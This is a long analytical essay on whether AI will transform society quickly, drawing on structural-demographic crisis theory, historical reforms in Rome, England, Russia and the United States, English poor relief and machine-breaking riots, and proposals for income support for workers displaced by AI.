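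They divide the process into four stages: researchers develop a method, companies turn it into products, individuals learn to use them, and organisations and laws change to take advantage of them. Something different limits how fast each stage can go, and better models mostly speed up the first. Narayanan's slides of the same title use the electrification of factories as a precedent. Owners at first replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and gained little. Productivity rose some forty years after the first power stations, when manufacturers had given each machine its own motor, redesigned their buildings and learned to manage the work differently.

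Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous, and for good reason. The essay describes software for detecting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it. Even where people take up AI quickly, they may not use it much. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

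If AI's benefits and harms come from how it is used, a society has many opportunities to shape them after a model exists. Employers can redesign jobs, insurers can refuse to cover an unsafe product, and regulators can require tests. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend resilience over attempts to predict or prevent every harm. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), gives an example of the limits of prediction. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, forecast what AI would be like by 2026. His forecasts of the technology were very accurate, but his forecasts of its effects on society were mostly wrong, as he has acknowledged.

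The blogger Scott Alexander, who also co-wrote *AI 2027*, objected that the essay hardly discusses recursive self-improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that it would not lead to superintelligence, because the main bottlenecks lie outside the AI system. A model that redesigns itself still cannot shorten a clinical trial or get an airline to trust it. As an example of how stubborn such bottlenecks are, they cite air traffic control, which still runs on mid-20th-century technology although everyone involved knows the consequences of the delay.

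*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of the essay, argues that a slow change can still be a break with the past. This is a fair point about the word "normal". Industrialisation took generations, and it changed nearly every institution in Britain. People could also hand over one decision after another to AI without any sudden event, as in the gradual scenarios that Jedlička criticised. But slowness matters for a system crisis because it gives people time to notice the damage and respond.

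In September 2026 Narayanan discussed the newer evidence from Anthropic and warned against equating task automation with faster progress. He used software engineering as a precedent. Many companies now let AI write nearly all their code, which some people had expected to cause an explosion of new software. According to Narayanan, companies release software somewhat faster, but it is unclear whether users are any better off. He expects people to keep the work that nobody can specify as a task, such as deciding what is worth building, and considers this human bottleneck essential for staying in control.

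Narayanan makes an exception for AI systems that run the whole research process without people. That closed loop could break the balance, and he thinks regulators should concentrate on it. He and those who expect an explosion therefore agree more about what to watch than their slogans suggest, though they disagree about how near the closed loop is and how much would follow from it.

### What the observations of 2026 support

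METR's report is the best evidence so far for the first premise of MacAskill and Moorhouse, that AI can take over a large part of research. It provides much less evidence for their conclusion that a century of technological progress will fit into a decade. The doubling is in AI models' scores on well-specified tasks, and nobody has measured a comparable acceleration in medicine, energy or manufacturing. OpenAI's figures and the models' weakness at judgment fit Narayanan's expectation that people will remain a bottleneck, at least for now. The years in the table above strongly support the second premise, that decision-making will not speed up to match.

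News about models is a poor test of the normal-technology view. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that neither a disappointing release nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about it, because their claim concerns adoption. This is consistent, but evidence against them would have to come from how quickly institutions change. Their claim about speed limits would look doubtful if hospitals, courts or building firms reorganised around AI within a year or two. It would look very strong if AI research stayed twice as fast for five years while most workplaces changed only a little.

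Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, proposes five tests for whether AI is still an ordinary technological revolution: (1) whether performance remains predictable; (2) whether systems improve themselves without human oversight; (3) whether audits reduce harm faster than it grows; (4) whether computing power, energy and data still set limits; and (5) whether schools, labour markets and laws adapt within years or are overwhelmed within months. In late 2026, the results of the second and fourth tests are still reassuring. People still direct the research, and the shortage of computing power for experiments helps explain why Cotra's tenfold speed-up of labour only doubles progress. The fifth test matters most for a system crisis, but its result can be clear only after the fact.

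Makrehchi adds that history contains no true singularity, because societies eventually absorbed every great disruption into new institutions. He includes the exchange of crops, animals and diseases that followed Columbus's voyage of 1492. Smallpox and other diseases, together with conquest and forced labour, killed most of the people of the Americas and helped destroy the Aztec and Inca states. The new institutions that absorbed the change belonged largely to the conquerors. The fact that past disruptions were eventually absorbed is therefore weak evidence that a particular society will survive.

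The argument from adoption has a more serious gap. Electricity raised productivity only after thousands of factories had installed it, but a new weapon can do damage with a single user. If AI helped a small group make a dangerous pathogen, slow adoption in hospitals would protect nobody and might make matters worse, since the defenders would still be using older tools. AI research is another exception, because the developers of AI are also the first to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that the economy as a whole will change slowly, but their argument is much less reassuring about attacks, arms races between states or research inside a few companies, where a break is most likely to start.

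### Whether AI can speed institutions up as well

MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to start using AI tools for advice and negotiation now, and to remove rules that make it needlessly hard for officials to use them. This would raise m, the speed limit in the equation. How much it could raise m depends on which steps in making a rule take the most time.

Some of the time needed to make a law goes to reading evidence, drafting clauses and translating them. AI can already do much of this work. If it took up 13 of the 39 months that the EU needed for its AI Act, and AI made it ten times faster, it would take 1.3 months and the whole process would take about 27. As in Anthropic's laboratory, speeding up one part tenfold speeds up the whole process by much less.

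Waiting and disagreement take up the rest of the time. Elections come at fixed intervals, and courts have to give both sides time to prepare. In the talks on autonomous weapons, Russia resisted binding rules and the United States proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement. Drafting the text faster would not have changed what either government wanted. AI might help a little by suggesting compromises or making it easier to verify compliance, but states that benefit from having no rule will still refuse one.

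Opponents of a rule can use the same tools. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received 22 million public comments on its plan to repeal rules requiring equal treatment of internet traffic. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake, many from automated programs far cruder than today's AI. If an agency receives ten times as many submissions, it may be no faster even with an AI system to read them.

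Governments can save more time by deciding in advance. Italy's regulator could act within four months because legislators had already defined its powers. Legislators could give other regulators similar standing powers over AI, with conditions for using them. But those powers would need limits, because some delays are useful. A second reading, a notice period or an appeal gives people time to find mistakes and organise resistance. By contrast, the German parliament took a single day, 23 March 1933, to pass the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament.

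## Why some past crises ended in reform and most in violence

In March 1933, while the German parliament was handing its powers to Hitler, Franklin Roosevelt became president of the United States, where, as in Germany, about a quarter of the workforce was unemployed. Over the next few years Congress gave workers the right to bargain collectively and set up old-age pensions, and elections went ahead as usual. The same depression helped bring dictatorship to one country and reform to the other. Structural-demographic theory, an attempt to measure the pressures that build up before a political crisis, explains fairly well how societies get into crises but much less well how they get out.

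### Three pressures and an index

The American sociologist Jack Goldstone developed the theory to explain why early modern states in England, France, Turkey and China broke down. Peter Turchin, originally a population ecologist, later turned it into mathematical models.

*Crises Averted* (Hoyer, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) describes how the pressures typically build up. A society expands until it runs short of new land, but its population keeps growing, so more people compete for the same work and wages fall. Landowners and employers grow rich on cheap labour. Soon the number of rich and educated people grows faster than the number of high offices, and more of them are disappointed. Those already at the top use their influence to keep their taxes low, so the state runs short of money just when it has to deal with unrest. By then a riot or a failed harvest can start a revolt that the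 government would have contained fifty years earlier.

The disappointed candidates matter because poor people seldom overthrow a government without leaders from higher up in society. Robespierre and Lenin were both lawyers. In 19th-century China, the Qing government let more people pass its civil service examinations without creating more posts for them. Hong Xiuquan, who led the Taiping rebellion, had failed those examinations four times.

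Turchin multiplies the three pressures (falling living standards, too many would-be elites and a weakened state) to get a political stress index. Georgescu (2023), in *The structural-demographic theory revisited*, gives the version for industrial societies, which comes to

Ψ = (U × Y / w) × (E / s) × D(1 − T)

The first bracket stands for popular discontent. In it, w is the median wage divided by output per head, U is the share of people who live in cities, and Y is the share aged 20 to 29. E is the number of elites and s is their income. D is public debt as a share of output, and T is the share of people who trust the government.

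Suppose that w falls by a fifth, the number of elites rises by half, their incomes fall by a tenth, debt rises by half, and distrust rises from 40 to 60 per cent. The index then rises by a factor of 1.25 × 1.5 × 1.11 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 4.7, although none of its components has changed by more than half. Modest problems can therefore look very dangerous on the index when they occur together.

Multiplying the index's components also has the odd result that a country without public debt would score zero, however poor its people were. The United States had little debt before the First World War, but it also had little revenue, so its government would have struggled to pay for anything new.

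### Where technology comes in

The formula has no separate term for technology. In the theory, wages fall behind because the supply of workers outgrows the demand for them. This is a reasonable explanation for a farming society with a fixed amount of land, but it fit poorly when Georgescu tested it on the modern United States. Automation accounts for 63 per cent of the variation in real wages among 500 groups of workers between 1980 and 2016, and labour supply for only about 11 per cent.

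The part about elites did no better. Turchin and Korotayev had calculated the number and income of American elites from the relative wage instead of measuring them, so a fall in that wage raised the index in three ways. In their model, elite incomes peak around 1987 and then drop steeply. Georgescu found that the share of income going to the best-paid fifth of households kept rising, and when she put household survey data into the formula, the index stayed flat. But her measure can't capture the overcrowding the theory describes, because the top fifth always contains a fifth of households.

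In 2010 Turchin used the theory to predict growing instability in the United States and Western Europe over the next decade. Turchin and Korotayev (2020) checked this forecast in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade* and judged that it had come true. *Squeezed from the top*, a study of eighty years of Chilean history, also found that the index tended to rise before major political conflicts. But a single forecast proves little, and Georgescu calculates that the relative wage, debt, distrust and the share of young adults together explain only about 18 per cent of the variation in American demonstrations.

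In a rapid AI boom the important term would be w, the median wage relative to output per head, because it can fall without anyone becoming poorer. If output per head doubled while the median wage stayed the same, w would halve and the index would double. It is uncertain whether people would then rebel, because the theory is best supported by evidence from pre-industrial societies, where falling wages often meant hunger.

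*State Crisis Theory* (Hartley, 2024) separates crises of worsening scarcity from crises that happen amid plenty. Growth can be destabilising because it creates newly rich groups who challenge the old rulers. Coal also brought workers together in cities, where they could organise. A crisis caused by AI would probably also come amid growing wealth, but it might weaken workers instead of bringing them together, because a strike achieves little if the employer no longer needs the strikers.

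### 168 crises and their endings

*All Crises are Unhappy in Their Own Way* (Hoyer, Holder and colleagues, 2025) presents a database of 168 crises from prehistoric to industrial times. The database is part of Seshat, a databank of world history that Turchin helped to build. The paper scores the severity of a crisis by counting how many of 15 outcomes occurred.

| Affected | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| Population | Decline, collapse, epidemic |
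| Elites | Loss of position, extermination |
| Public order | Uprising, revolution, successful revolution, civil war, crisis lasting over a century |
| State | Break-up, loss of the capital, foreign conquest, murder of the ruler, removal of the ruler |

Each outcome counts for one point, so the murder of a ruler adds as much as a civil war. In Seshat's *Crisis Consequences*, the public table of outcomes, the end of China's Western Han dynasty would score three points: one each for an uprising, a murdered emperor and elites who lost their position. But the entry stops in AD 9, when the minister Wang Mang took the throne, so it leaves out the much bloodier revolts that overthrew him in AD 23.

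Past crises ended in very different ways. According to *What factors allow societies to survive a crisis?* (FJehn, 2024), a summary of an earlier version of the research, about half of the crises involved a civil war, but only about 5 per cent ended in some kind of collapse. The median crisis lasted 22 years, and some lasted more than two centuries. In the 2024 preprint, Hoyer, Holder and colleagues compared the outcomes with each society's territory, religion, administrative size and date. None of these predicted the outcomes well, nor did one outcome predict another, and they concluded that there is no typical crisis.

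Most crises led to no reform, and severe ones led to no more reform than mild ones. FJehn reports that reforms followed 65 per cent of the crises with a revolution but only 23 per cent of the others. Part of this gap may be almost automatic, because revolutionaries who win usually write a new constitution, which counts as a reform.

Hoyer, Whitehouse and colleagues compare the pattern to a ginkgo leaf, with similar pressures as the narrow stem and a wide range of outcomes as the fan. The evidence that outcomes varied is much stronger than the evidence that the pressures were similar. Nobody has calculated the stress index for all 168 societies, and for many of them the necessary figures don't exist. Hoyer and colleagues acknowledge that a crisis may have ended mildly because the pressure was lower to begin with.

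Missing data also affect the severity scores. For the collapse of the Classic Maya, the table marks six of the 15 outcomes as present or probably present and another six as unknown, so the true score could be from six to 12. If researchers count the unknowns as zeros, poorly documented disasters will look mild.

Seshat has had this problem before. In 2019, several of the databank's founders published a study in *Nature* on whether belief in moralising gods came before or after complex societies, as recounted in *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of Turchin's field (Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos, 2026). *Nature* now lists the study as retracted because critics found that most of the relevant data were missing. The study had treated these gaps as evidence that there were no such gods, and its result reversed when the gaps were left out.

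Many historians object on a more basic level that a handful of variables leaves out coincidence and local context, which often explain an event. Supporters of the theory have also tested it less than its reputation suggests. Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos found 35 works on it, of which sixteen apply it to particular cases and only two set out to test it. One of the two is by Georgescu, and the other is Turchin and Korotayev's assessment of their own forecast.

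### Four crises that ended in reform

Hoyer, Whitehouse and colleagues picked out four societies in which unrest had already turned violent but no civil war or collapse followed.

The oldest case is early Rome, from 494 to 287 BC. A few hereditary families, the patricians, held the high offices and much of the best land. A farmer who fell into debt while away at war could end up in bondage to his creditor. In 494 BC, according to Roman tradition, the other citizens (the plebeians) walked out of the city and camped on a hill. Over the next two centuries the patricians gave in step by step, usually after another protest. They accepted officials called tribunes to protect the plebeians, abolished bondage for debt and opened high office to plebeians. In 287 BC they agreed that laws passed by the plebeian assembly would bind everyone.

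Rome's neighbours bore much of the burden, because Rome conquered their land and settled its own poor on it. The peace held for about 150 years. Then in 133 BC a group of senators killed the tribune Tiberius Gracchus, who wanted to redistribute land again, and a century of intermittent civil war followed. The details of the early protests are uncertain, since the fullest surviving account is by Livy, who wrote more than four centuries after the first walkout.

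In England, Hoyer and colleagues date the crisis from 1819 to 1838, though the strikes and riots went on until 1848. Workers had crowded into industrial cities where wages were low and disease was common, while universities were producing more and more graduates. In August 1819 cavalry charged a crowd in Manchester that had gathered to demand the vote, and killed at least fifteen people. Parliament extended the vote to more of the middle class in 1832, changed poor relief in 1834, voted in 1846 to drop the tariffs that kept bread expensive, and gave the vote to many working men in the towns in 1867. But it rejected the People's Charter, the protesters' list of demands, three times, and some men had no vote until 1918.

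Landowners lost their protected grain prices, and England has had no revolution or civil war since. Millions of people emigrated, which relieved some of the pressure at home, but they often settled on land that colonists had taken from Indigenous peoples in Australia, New Zealand and Canada. Whether this counts as a success also depends on whether one includes Ireland, which belonged to the same state and where about a million people died in the famine that began in 1845.

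Russia's reforms came after its defeat in the Crimean War. Alexander II, who ruled from 1855 to 1881, inherited heavy debts, restless serfs and a nobility that had murdered his grandfather. He freed the serfs in 1861 and later reformed the courts, schools and tax collection. To get the nobles to agree, he made the peasants pay for their land, with interest, over 49 years, and many ended up with less land than they had farmed before. Some nobles suffered too, and the number of gentry estates fell by about 8 per cent between 1862 and 1877.

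Peasant revolts died down after the early 1860s, but revolutionaries killed Alexander II in 1881, and revolutions followed in 1905 and 1917. Hoyer and colleagues acknowledge that Russia may only have delayed its crisis. Even the calm of the 1860s was limited to part of the empire. The Russian army spent more than a year crushing an uprising in Poland, and in 1864 it finished driving most of the Circassians out of the Caucasus, with enormous loss of life.

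Hoyer and colleagues date the crisis in the United States to between 1914 and 1939, although some reforms began earlier. Industrial wealth had grown much faster than wages, and strikes often ended in bloodshed. In April 1914 militiamen and company guards attacked a camp of striking miners at Ludlow, Colorado, and about twenty people died, most of them women and children. Congress had introduced an income tax in 1913, and in 1935 it protected the right to form unions and created federal pensions and unemployment insurance.

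The burden fell on the rich, through high top tax rates, and on people who had no say in the matter. The Immigration Act of 1924 reduced competition for jobs by keeping foreigners out. Leading universities tightened admissions, partly to limit the number of Jewish students, which also happened to reduce the number of would-be elites. The labour and pension laws excluded farm and domestic workers, and therefore most Black workers. The United States has not had a second civil war, but by Hoyer and colleagues' measures, the improvement lasted until the 1970s, when inequality began to grow again.

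### The same plague in Egypt and England

Hoyer, Francois and colleagues offer as a contrast 14th-century Egypt under the Mamluks, a ruling class of soldiers whom earlier rulers had bought as slaves and trained. Inequality was already growing when floods ruined the food supply and the Black Death arrived. The government spent huge sums on monuments to its rulers and did little to relieve the suffering. Civil war broke out, and the sultan was among those killed.

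Hoyer, Francois and colleagues write that the Mamluk empire fell not long afterwards, but the Ottomans conquered it only in 1517, about 170 years after the plague reached Egypt. Russia's monarchy lasted 56 years after it freed the serfs. Judged only by the survival of the political order, the Mamluks did better than the reforming tsar. But they served their subjects very badly, and their subjects had no peaceful way to make them change course. Hartley calls such a response "entrenchment", in which elites strengthen the state's power and resist change. If entrenchment worked well enough for long enough, it would amount to lock-in.

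FJehn compares Egypt with England, where the same plague led to higher wages and more freedom for workers. English elites resisted these changes. In 1351 Parliament tried to hold wages at their pre-plague level, and in 1381 the government crushed a peasants' revolt. Wages rose anyway because landlords competed for the few workers who were left. In Egypt, a Mamluk officer usually held the income of a village only as long as he kept his post, so he had good reason to take as much as he could from the peasants and little reason to repair canals that would benefit his successor. This fits the argument in *Navigating polycrisis* (Hoyer, Bennett and colleagues, 2023) that the effect of a shock depends largely on institutions that took decades or centuries to develop.

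### Inequality, state capacity and the consent of elites

Hoyer, Francois and colleagues conclude that governments today should reverse inequality, build a state that can tax and deliver services, and get the wealthy to accept some losses for the sake of stability.

The evidence on inequality is mixed. In the United States wages caught up and the peace lasted, but the Depression and two world wars also destroyed many large fortunes, so it is hard to tell how much the reforms achieved. Rome fits the lesson less well. By about 250 BC wealthy Romans had taken over much of the land meant for poor citizens, yet there was no major popular revolt for another century. The plebeians kept their tribunes and their assembly, however. Russia's peasants got some land but no national parliament until 1906, and their peace was the shortest of the four. A say in government may matter as much as a fairer share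 of the wealth, though with so few cases this is only a hint.

The case for a capable state is stronger. Britain and the United States could pay for their reforms and kept adding to them for decades, while Russia had little money to help its freed serfs. But FJehn reports that states with more complex administrations reformed less often, so adding officials and departments is not enough. A stronger state is also better at repression. American governors sent troops against strikers, and Alexander II's army was most effective in Poland and the Caucasus.

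Elite consent is the hardest of the three to assess. Hoyer and colleagues point out that reform works best early, while the state still has money, but that is also when elites are gaining most from the existing order. They credit the elites in their four cases with unusual foresight, but the concessions mostly came after protest or bloodshed. John D. Rockefeller Jr., whose family controlled the mine at Ludlow, began to promote talks with elected worker representatives only after the killings there.

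Elites also had practical reasons to give way. The patricians needed plebeians to fight in their almost constant wars, and factory owners needed people to run the machines. AI could weaken this pressure. If a government can fight with drones and a company can produce without most of its staff, a walkout hurts those in power much less. The people affected would then have to rely on goodwill, or on rights and votes they had secured while their work was still needed.

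A bigger problem with all three lessons is that Hoyer and colleagues chose their cases for their good outcomes and did not examine the failures in the same detail. Some elites gave up a great deal and still faced revolution. On the night of 4 August 1789, French nobles and clergy in the National Assembly renounced their feudal privileges, and the Terror began four years later. Mikhail Gorbachev opened up the Soviet political system from above, and the country broke up within seven years of his taking office. To test whether concessions work, researchers would need to start with many societies entering a crisis, and the 168 cases would be a good first sample. They would then need to record how each society's elites responded before comparing the outcomes.

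All four societies were also large powers that had recently gained territory, so we can't use them to separate the effect of reform from the effect of conquest. Hoyer and colleagues reply that France and Spain also had empires but still had revolutions, and that Ireland had more emigration per person than England but also more unrest. This is good evidence that empire and emigration were not enough to prevent unrest, but it leaves open whether reform would have worked without them. A worldwide crisis would leave no empty frontier and no foreign land to hand out. Wealth from AI might serve the same purpose without taking land from anyone, provided that governments could tax it.

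The reforms were also slow. Rome's took two centuries, and England's took 48 years, from the Manchester killings of 1819 to the extension of the vote in 1867. That gave protesters time to fail, regroup and try again, and elites time to learn that a concession had not ruined them. If AI cut the relative wage sharply within five years, there might be time for only one attempt at reform.

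## Protecting the people whom new technology displaces

A government has more time in a crisis if it can already support people who lose their work. England had such a system when the Industrial Revolution began. The economists Avner Greif and Murat Iyigun think it helps explain why England had no revolution even though machines destroyed so many of its trades, and perhaps why so many of the period's inventors were English.

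### How a safety net could encourage invention

Greif and Iyigun (2013) argue in *Social Organizations, Violence & Modern Growth* that when a labour-saving machine threatens the livelihoods of people who already live close to hunger, they may attack the machine or its owner. Investors know this, so some inventions never get built. Suppose a machine costs £80 and will earn £100 if it survives, but there is a one in four chance that a crowd will smash it first. The expected income is £75, so the machine isn't worth building. If the risk falls to one in eight, the expected income rises to £87.50 and the machine becomes worth building.

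If people who lose their work have a dependable minimum income, they don't go hungry, so they have less reason to riot and investors have less to fear. The income also makes it easier for people of modest means to risk their savings on an idea, because failure won't leave them destitute.

*Social Institutions, Violence, and Innovations* (Greif and Iyigun, 2012) illustrates the danger with John Kay, who began making his flying shuttle, a device that sped up weaving, in Colchester in 1733. Within two months, the local weavers had petitioned the king to stop him. Kay did not move to France until 1747, after years of lawsuits against manufacturers who used the shuttle without paying him, so his story illustrates weak patents at least as well as it illustrates the weavers' anger.

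### A legal right to relief

From 1601 to 1834, the Old Poor Law required every English parish to support its own poor and let it tax local property to do so. Poor people had a legal right to this help, and most received it without having to enter a poorhouse. The system supported between 5 and 15 per cent of the population at any one time.

Greif and Iyigun (2013), in *What Did the Old Poor Law Really Accomplish?*, estimate that poor relief in England cost about 0.7 per cent of national output in 1750 and 1.7 per cent in 1803. In the 1780s England spent seven and a half times as much per person on relief as France, where relief depended more on donations and the goodwill of officials. The English right to relief was also limited, because from 1662 a parish could send people who needed help back to the parish where they had a legal claim. Many parishes didn't do this, and in 1803 about one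 in six people on relief was from another parish.

In China, most support came from the extended family, or clan. From the 11th century clans held property in trust for their poorer members. Clan elders would have to pay if a young man took a risk and failed, but they could also forbid him to take it. English taxpayers had no such power over the poor. In a simulation by Greif, Iyigun and a colleague, this difference was enough to keep China from industrialising even if the elders were only 11 per cent more averse to risk than the young. The simulation shows that this explanation is possible, but nobody has measured how cautious Chinese elders were. The point about control is still useful, because support from an employer or a relative often comes with conditions that a legal right does not.

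### Riots and patents in 39 counties

Greif and Iyigun tested the argument in England using data from 39 counties. They compared relief data for each of six years between 1685 and 1815 with the number of food riots in the period that followed, up to 1830. They allowed for a county's population, wealth, region, earlier riots and dependence on markets. A county that had about six shillings more per person to spend on relief each year (one standard deviation) had roughly 53 per cent fewer food riots.

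Greif and Iyigun's finding that relief reduced riots depends on the years included. Once they allow for changes that affected the whole country, the effect is no longer statistically significant. It returns only if they leave out the last period, 1816 to 1830, when counties with more relief had more riots. In their later paper, they conclude that relief kept the peace for over a century but that this effect faded around 1800, when relief began to encourage population growth. More workers then competed for jobs, which pushed wages down and brought the distress back. Another explanation seems to deserve as much attention. Many farm workers had no work after the Napoleonic Wars, which would have increased both relief and rioting in the same counties.

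It is hard to tell how far any of these correlations are causal. For most years the "relief" figure is the total of local taxes, only part of which went to the poor. It also leaves out friendly societies, the mutual insurance clubs to which about 40 per cent of households belonged in 1801. Officials often raised relief in response to riots or bad harvests, which would make relief look less effective at preventing unrest than it was. Greif and Iyigun tried to avoid this problem by predicting each county's relief from its usable land and its losses in the Black Death. They acknowledge that these are weak predictors, and the amount of usable land could easily affect food riots in other ways.

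The riot count is also weak evidence for the theory because most of the riots weren't about new technology. Of 101 major disturbances between 1770 and 1806, 13 were against new technology and 21 were about food. Relief might have calmed people who couldn't afford bread without doing much to protect machines. Protests over land and enclosure (the fencing-off of common land) were more frequent where relief was higher.

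Counties with more relief had more patents, but earlier riots made no clear difference to the number. This gives some support to the idea that relief let poor inventors take risks, and almost none to the idea that it worked by reducing the fear of violence. The numbers are small, with only 104 patents in the whole country in the first period. Mokyr (2020), in *Creative Destruction or Destructive Creation?*, points out that inventors patented only a small share of the important inventions. He adds that Parliament generally sided with industrialists against machine-breakers, using force when needed, so soldiers may have reassured investors more than poor relief did. Scotland never adopted the English law, and the authorities there put down riots by force, yet it produced James Watt and many other inventors.

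Greif and Iyigun also report that among 17 European states, those with better relief won more attention at the international exhibitions of 1851 and 1876. But wealth could explain this correlation, since a rich country could afford both good relief and good engineers. It is reasonable to think that relief reduced unrest in the 18th century, but the case that it caused the Industrial Revolution is weak.

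### Sixty years in which wages lagged

Relief did not give most workers a share of the gains, whatever it did for public order. Allen (2009) calculates in *Engels’ pause* that British output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 per cent. Wages therefore fell by about 23 per cent relative to output per worker, which would alone have raised Turchin's stress index by 30 per cent. Allen named the period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of Manchester's workers at the end of it. Over the next sixty years, wages grew faster than output per worker.

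Some workers lost much more than the average. According to *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market* (Allen, 2021), handloom weavers made up 10 per cent of the male workforce in 1820. They had earned high wages around 1800, when the new spinning machines produced more yarn than they could weave. Those wages encouraged inventors to perfect the power loom, and the weavers' earnings then collapsed. Many moved into other hand trades, such as knitting stockings, and drove down wages there as well. A woman making lace by hand could form about five meshes a minute; by the 1850s a steam-powered machine formed 40,000, and the price of lace had fallen to a two-hundredth of its former level. Well-paid, unionised men ran the machines, while the women who had made lace in their cottages lost the trade altogether.

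Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, disputes part of this picture. He finds that labour's share of national income changed little, because wages kept pace with productivity when measured against the prices of what workers produced. On that reading, wages lagged because the goods workers bought, such as food, rose in price relative to the goods they made. This bears on whether machines shifted income to capital, but a weaver's family was in much the same position under either explanation.

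### Luddites and threshing machines

Between 1811 and 1816, textile workers known as Luddites broke machines at night, first in Nottinghamshire and then in Yorkshire and Lancashire, even though England had the most generous poor relief in Europe. Many of them did not object to machinery itself. The Nottingham stocking knitters had used knitting frames for generations, and mainly attacked employers who used wide frames to make cheap, shoddy stockings or who hired untrained workers. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the authorities hanged 17 men at York in January 1813.

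The largest wave of unrest came in 1830. Farm labourers earned up to half of their winter income by threshing, or beating the grain out of the harvested crop. A horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive, so farmers needed far fewer of them. From August 1830 labourers burned barns, broke machines and sent threatening letters signed "Captain Swing". There were more than 3,000 incidents in 45 counties. The courts passed 252 death sentences, and the authorities carried out 19 of them.

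In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tested whether threshing machines led to riots. They used newspaper advertisements and farm surveys to identify which of 9,674 parishes had the machines. The probability of a riot was 26.1 per cent in parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6 per cent in parishes without one.

Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, so Caprettini and Voth also used differences in soil as a natural experiment. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and British farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with less clay had more machines and more riots in 1830, but had not been more riotous before. By this method, each additional machine led to about 6.4 more incidents, against fewer than 0.4 in a simple comparison. The higher figure is too high if taken literally, because the roughly 600 machines on record would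 have caused about 3,800 incidents, more than took place. The most likely reason is that many machines were never advertised. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had advertised one. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but the evidence that machines caused riots is much better than the evidence that relief prevented them.

The link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in the half of parishes closer to a manufacturing town as in the rest, presumably because labourers there could leave for other work. It was stronger where enclosure had taken away the commons on which labourers used to keep a cow. Poor relief evidently did not prevent the riots, which were worst in southern and eastern counties where many labourers already depended on it. The way parishes treated the people they supported had by then become a grievance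 too, and in Hampshire crowds pulled down parts of two workhouses.

A 2017 draft of the article, also called *Rage Against the Machines*, reported that for decades, farmers in the areas that had rioted adopted technology more slowly and inventors there took out fewer patents. That finding would fill the gap in Greif and Iyigun's argument, but the published article does not repeat it. In a post for the London School of Economics, Caprettini and Voth suggest that societies today should consider safety nets and alternative jobs instead of slowing down the technology.

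### The long quarrel over Speenhamland

In May 1795, after a terrible winter and a poor harvest, magistrates meeting in Speenhamland, Berkshire, decided to top up low wages from the poor tax. The amount depended on the price of bread and the size of the labourer's family. The practice was neither new nor universal, as VoxEU's *De-industrialisation, ‘new Speenhamland’ and neo-liberalism* notes, but the village gave its name to all such schemes.

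The economic historian Karl Polanyi thought Speenhamland had made the poor poorer. Jacobin's *When Richard Nixon Met Karl Polanyi* (2013) summarises his reasoning. Employers could pay less than a living wage because the parish made up the difference, and workers gained nothing by earning more because they lost the same amount in relief. For example, if the parish guaranteed ten shillings a week, a man whose wage rose from seven shillings to nine still had ten. He argued that productivity then fell, which left less money for relief. In 1969 an adviser to President Richard Nixon quoted Polanyi at length to argue against a plan for a guaranteed income for poor American families. Nixon was worried enough to have his staff check the history. Congress never passed the plan.

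Later research has mostly contradicted Polanyi. *In the Shadow of Speenhamland*, by Block and Somers, reviews four decades of it and concludes that the scheme could not have had the effects he described. In several counties that topped up wages, including Norfolk and Essex, farm wages were higher in 1824 than in 1795. *Welfare reform, 1834* uses that year's sharp cuts in relief to test whether relief had made people idle. If it had, a parish that saved £1 on relief should have become more productive, and its land rents should have risen by more than £1. The paper finds no sign of such a gain.

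Critics of the old system were partly right, since payments for each child do seem to have raised birth rates by the 1820s. But the law of 1834 aimed to make help so unpleasant that few would ask for it. *The new poor law and the health of the population* estimates that the cuts in help raised deaths among children aged one to four by 8 to 10 per cent. Polanyi's point about incentives still applies to any benefit that falls by a pound for every pound earned, even if Speenhamland did less damage than he believed.

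### Income support when AI takes the work

Proposals for helping workers displaced by AI differ mainly in how much work they assume will disappear. If most people who lose a job can find another, help with the move may be enough. Common suggestions include training grants and wage insurance, which the United States has offered to some workers over 50 who lost their jobs to foreign competition. The insurance paid half the difference between the old wage and a lower new one for up to two years. Workers just old enough to qualify went back to work sooner than those just too young. Such insurance would have helped a handloom weaver who took up stocking knitting, but not the knitters whose wages he pushed down.

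If paid work of every kind becomes scarce, people will need another source of income. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested that the government might take 3 per cent of the revenue from AI models and redistribute it. That October Anthropic published a list of policy ideas, from training grants to a national fund with a stake in AI. The US senator Bernie Sanders called that month for a tax on companies that replace workers with machines, and for a 32-hour week without loss of pay. In January 2026 Jason Stockwood, a British minister, said that people whose industries disappear might need some form of basic income, a regular payment without conditions. The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood recommend that governments rely more on taxing consumption as wages shrink, and eventually tax AI capital itself.

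These ideas differ greatly in scale. If wages would otherwise make up 60 per cent of output, paying half the average wage to a tenth of the workforce would cost 3 per cent of output, and paying it to half the workforce would cost 15 per cent. A 3 per cent tax on AI revenue would cover the smaller cost only if that revenue equalled total output.

Trials of basic income suggest that modest payments do not make most people stop working. In Finland, 2,000 unemployed people received €560 a month in 2017 and 2018 and kept it if they found a job. In the second year they worked about six days more than a comparison group, though a change in the rules for ordinary benefits complicates the comparison. In Germany, 122 people received €1,200 a month for three years, and results published in 2025 showed that they worked as much as people who did not receive it. In an American trial, 1,000 people on low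 incomes received $1,000 a month for three years and worked about 1.3 hours a week less than a group that received $50 a month.

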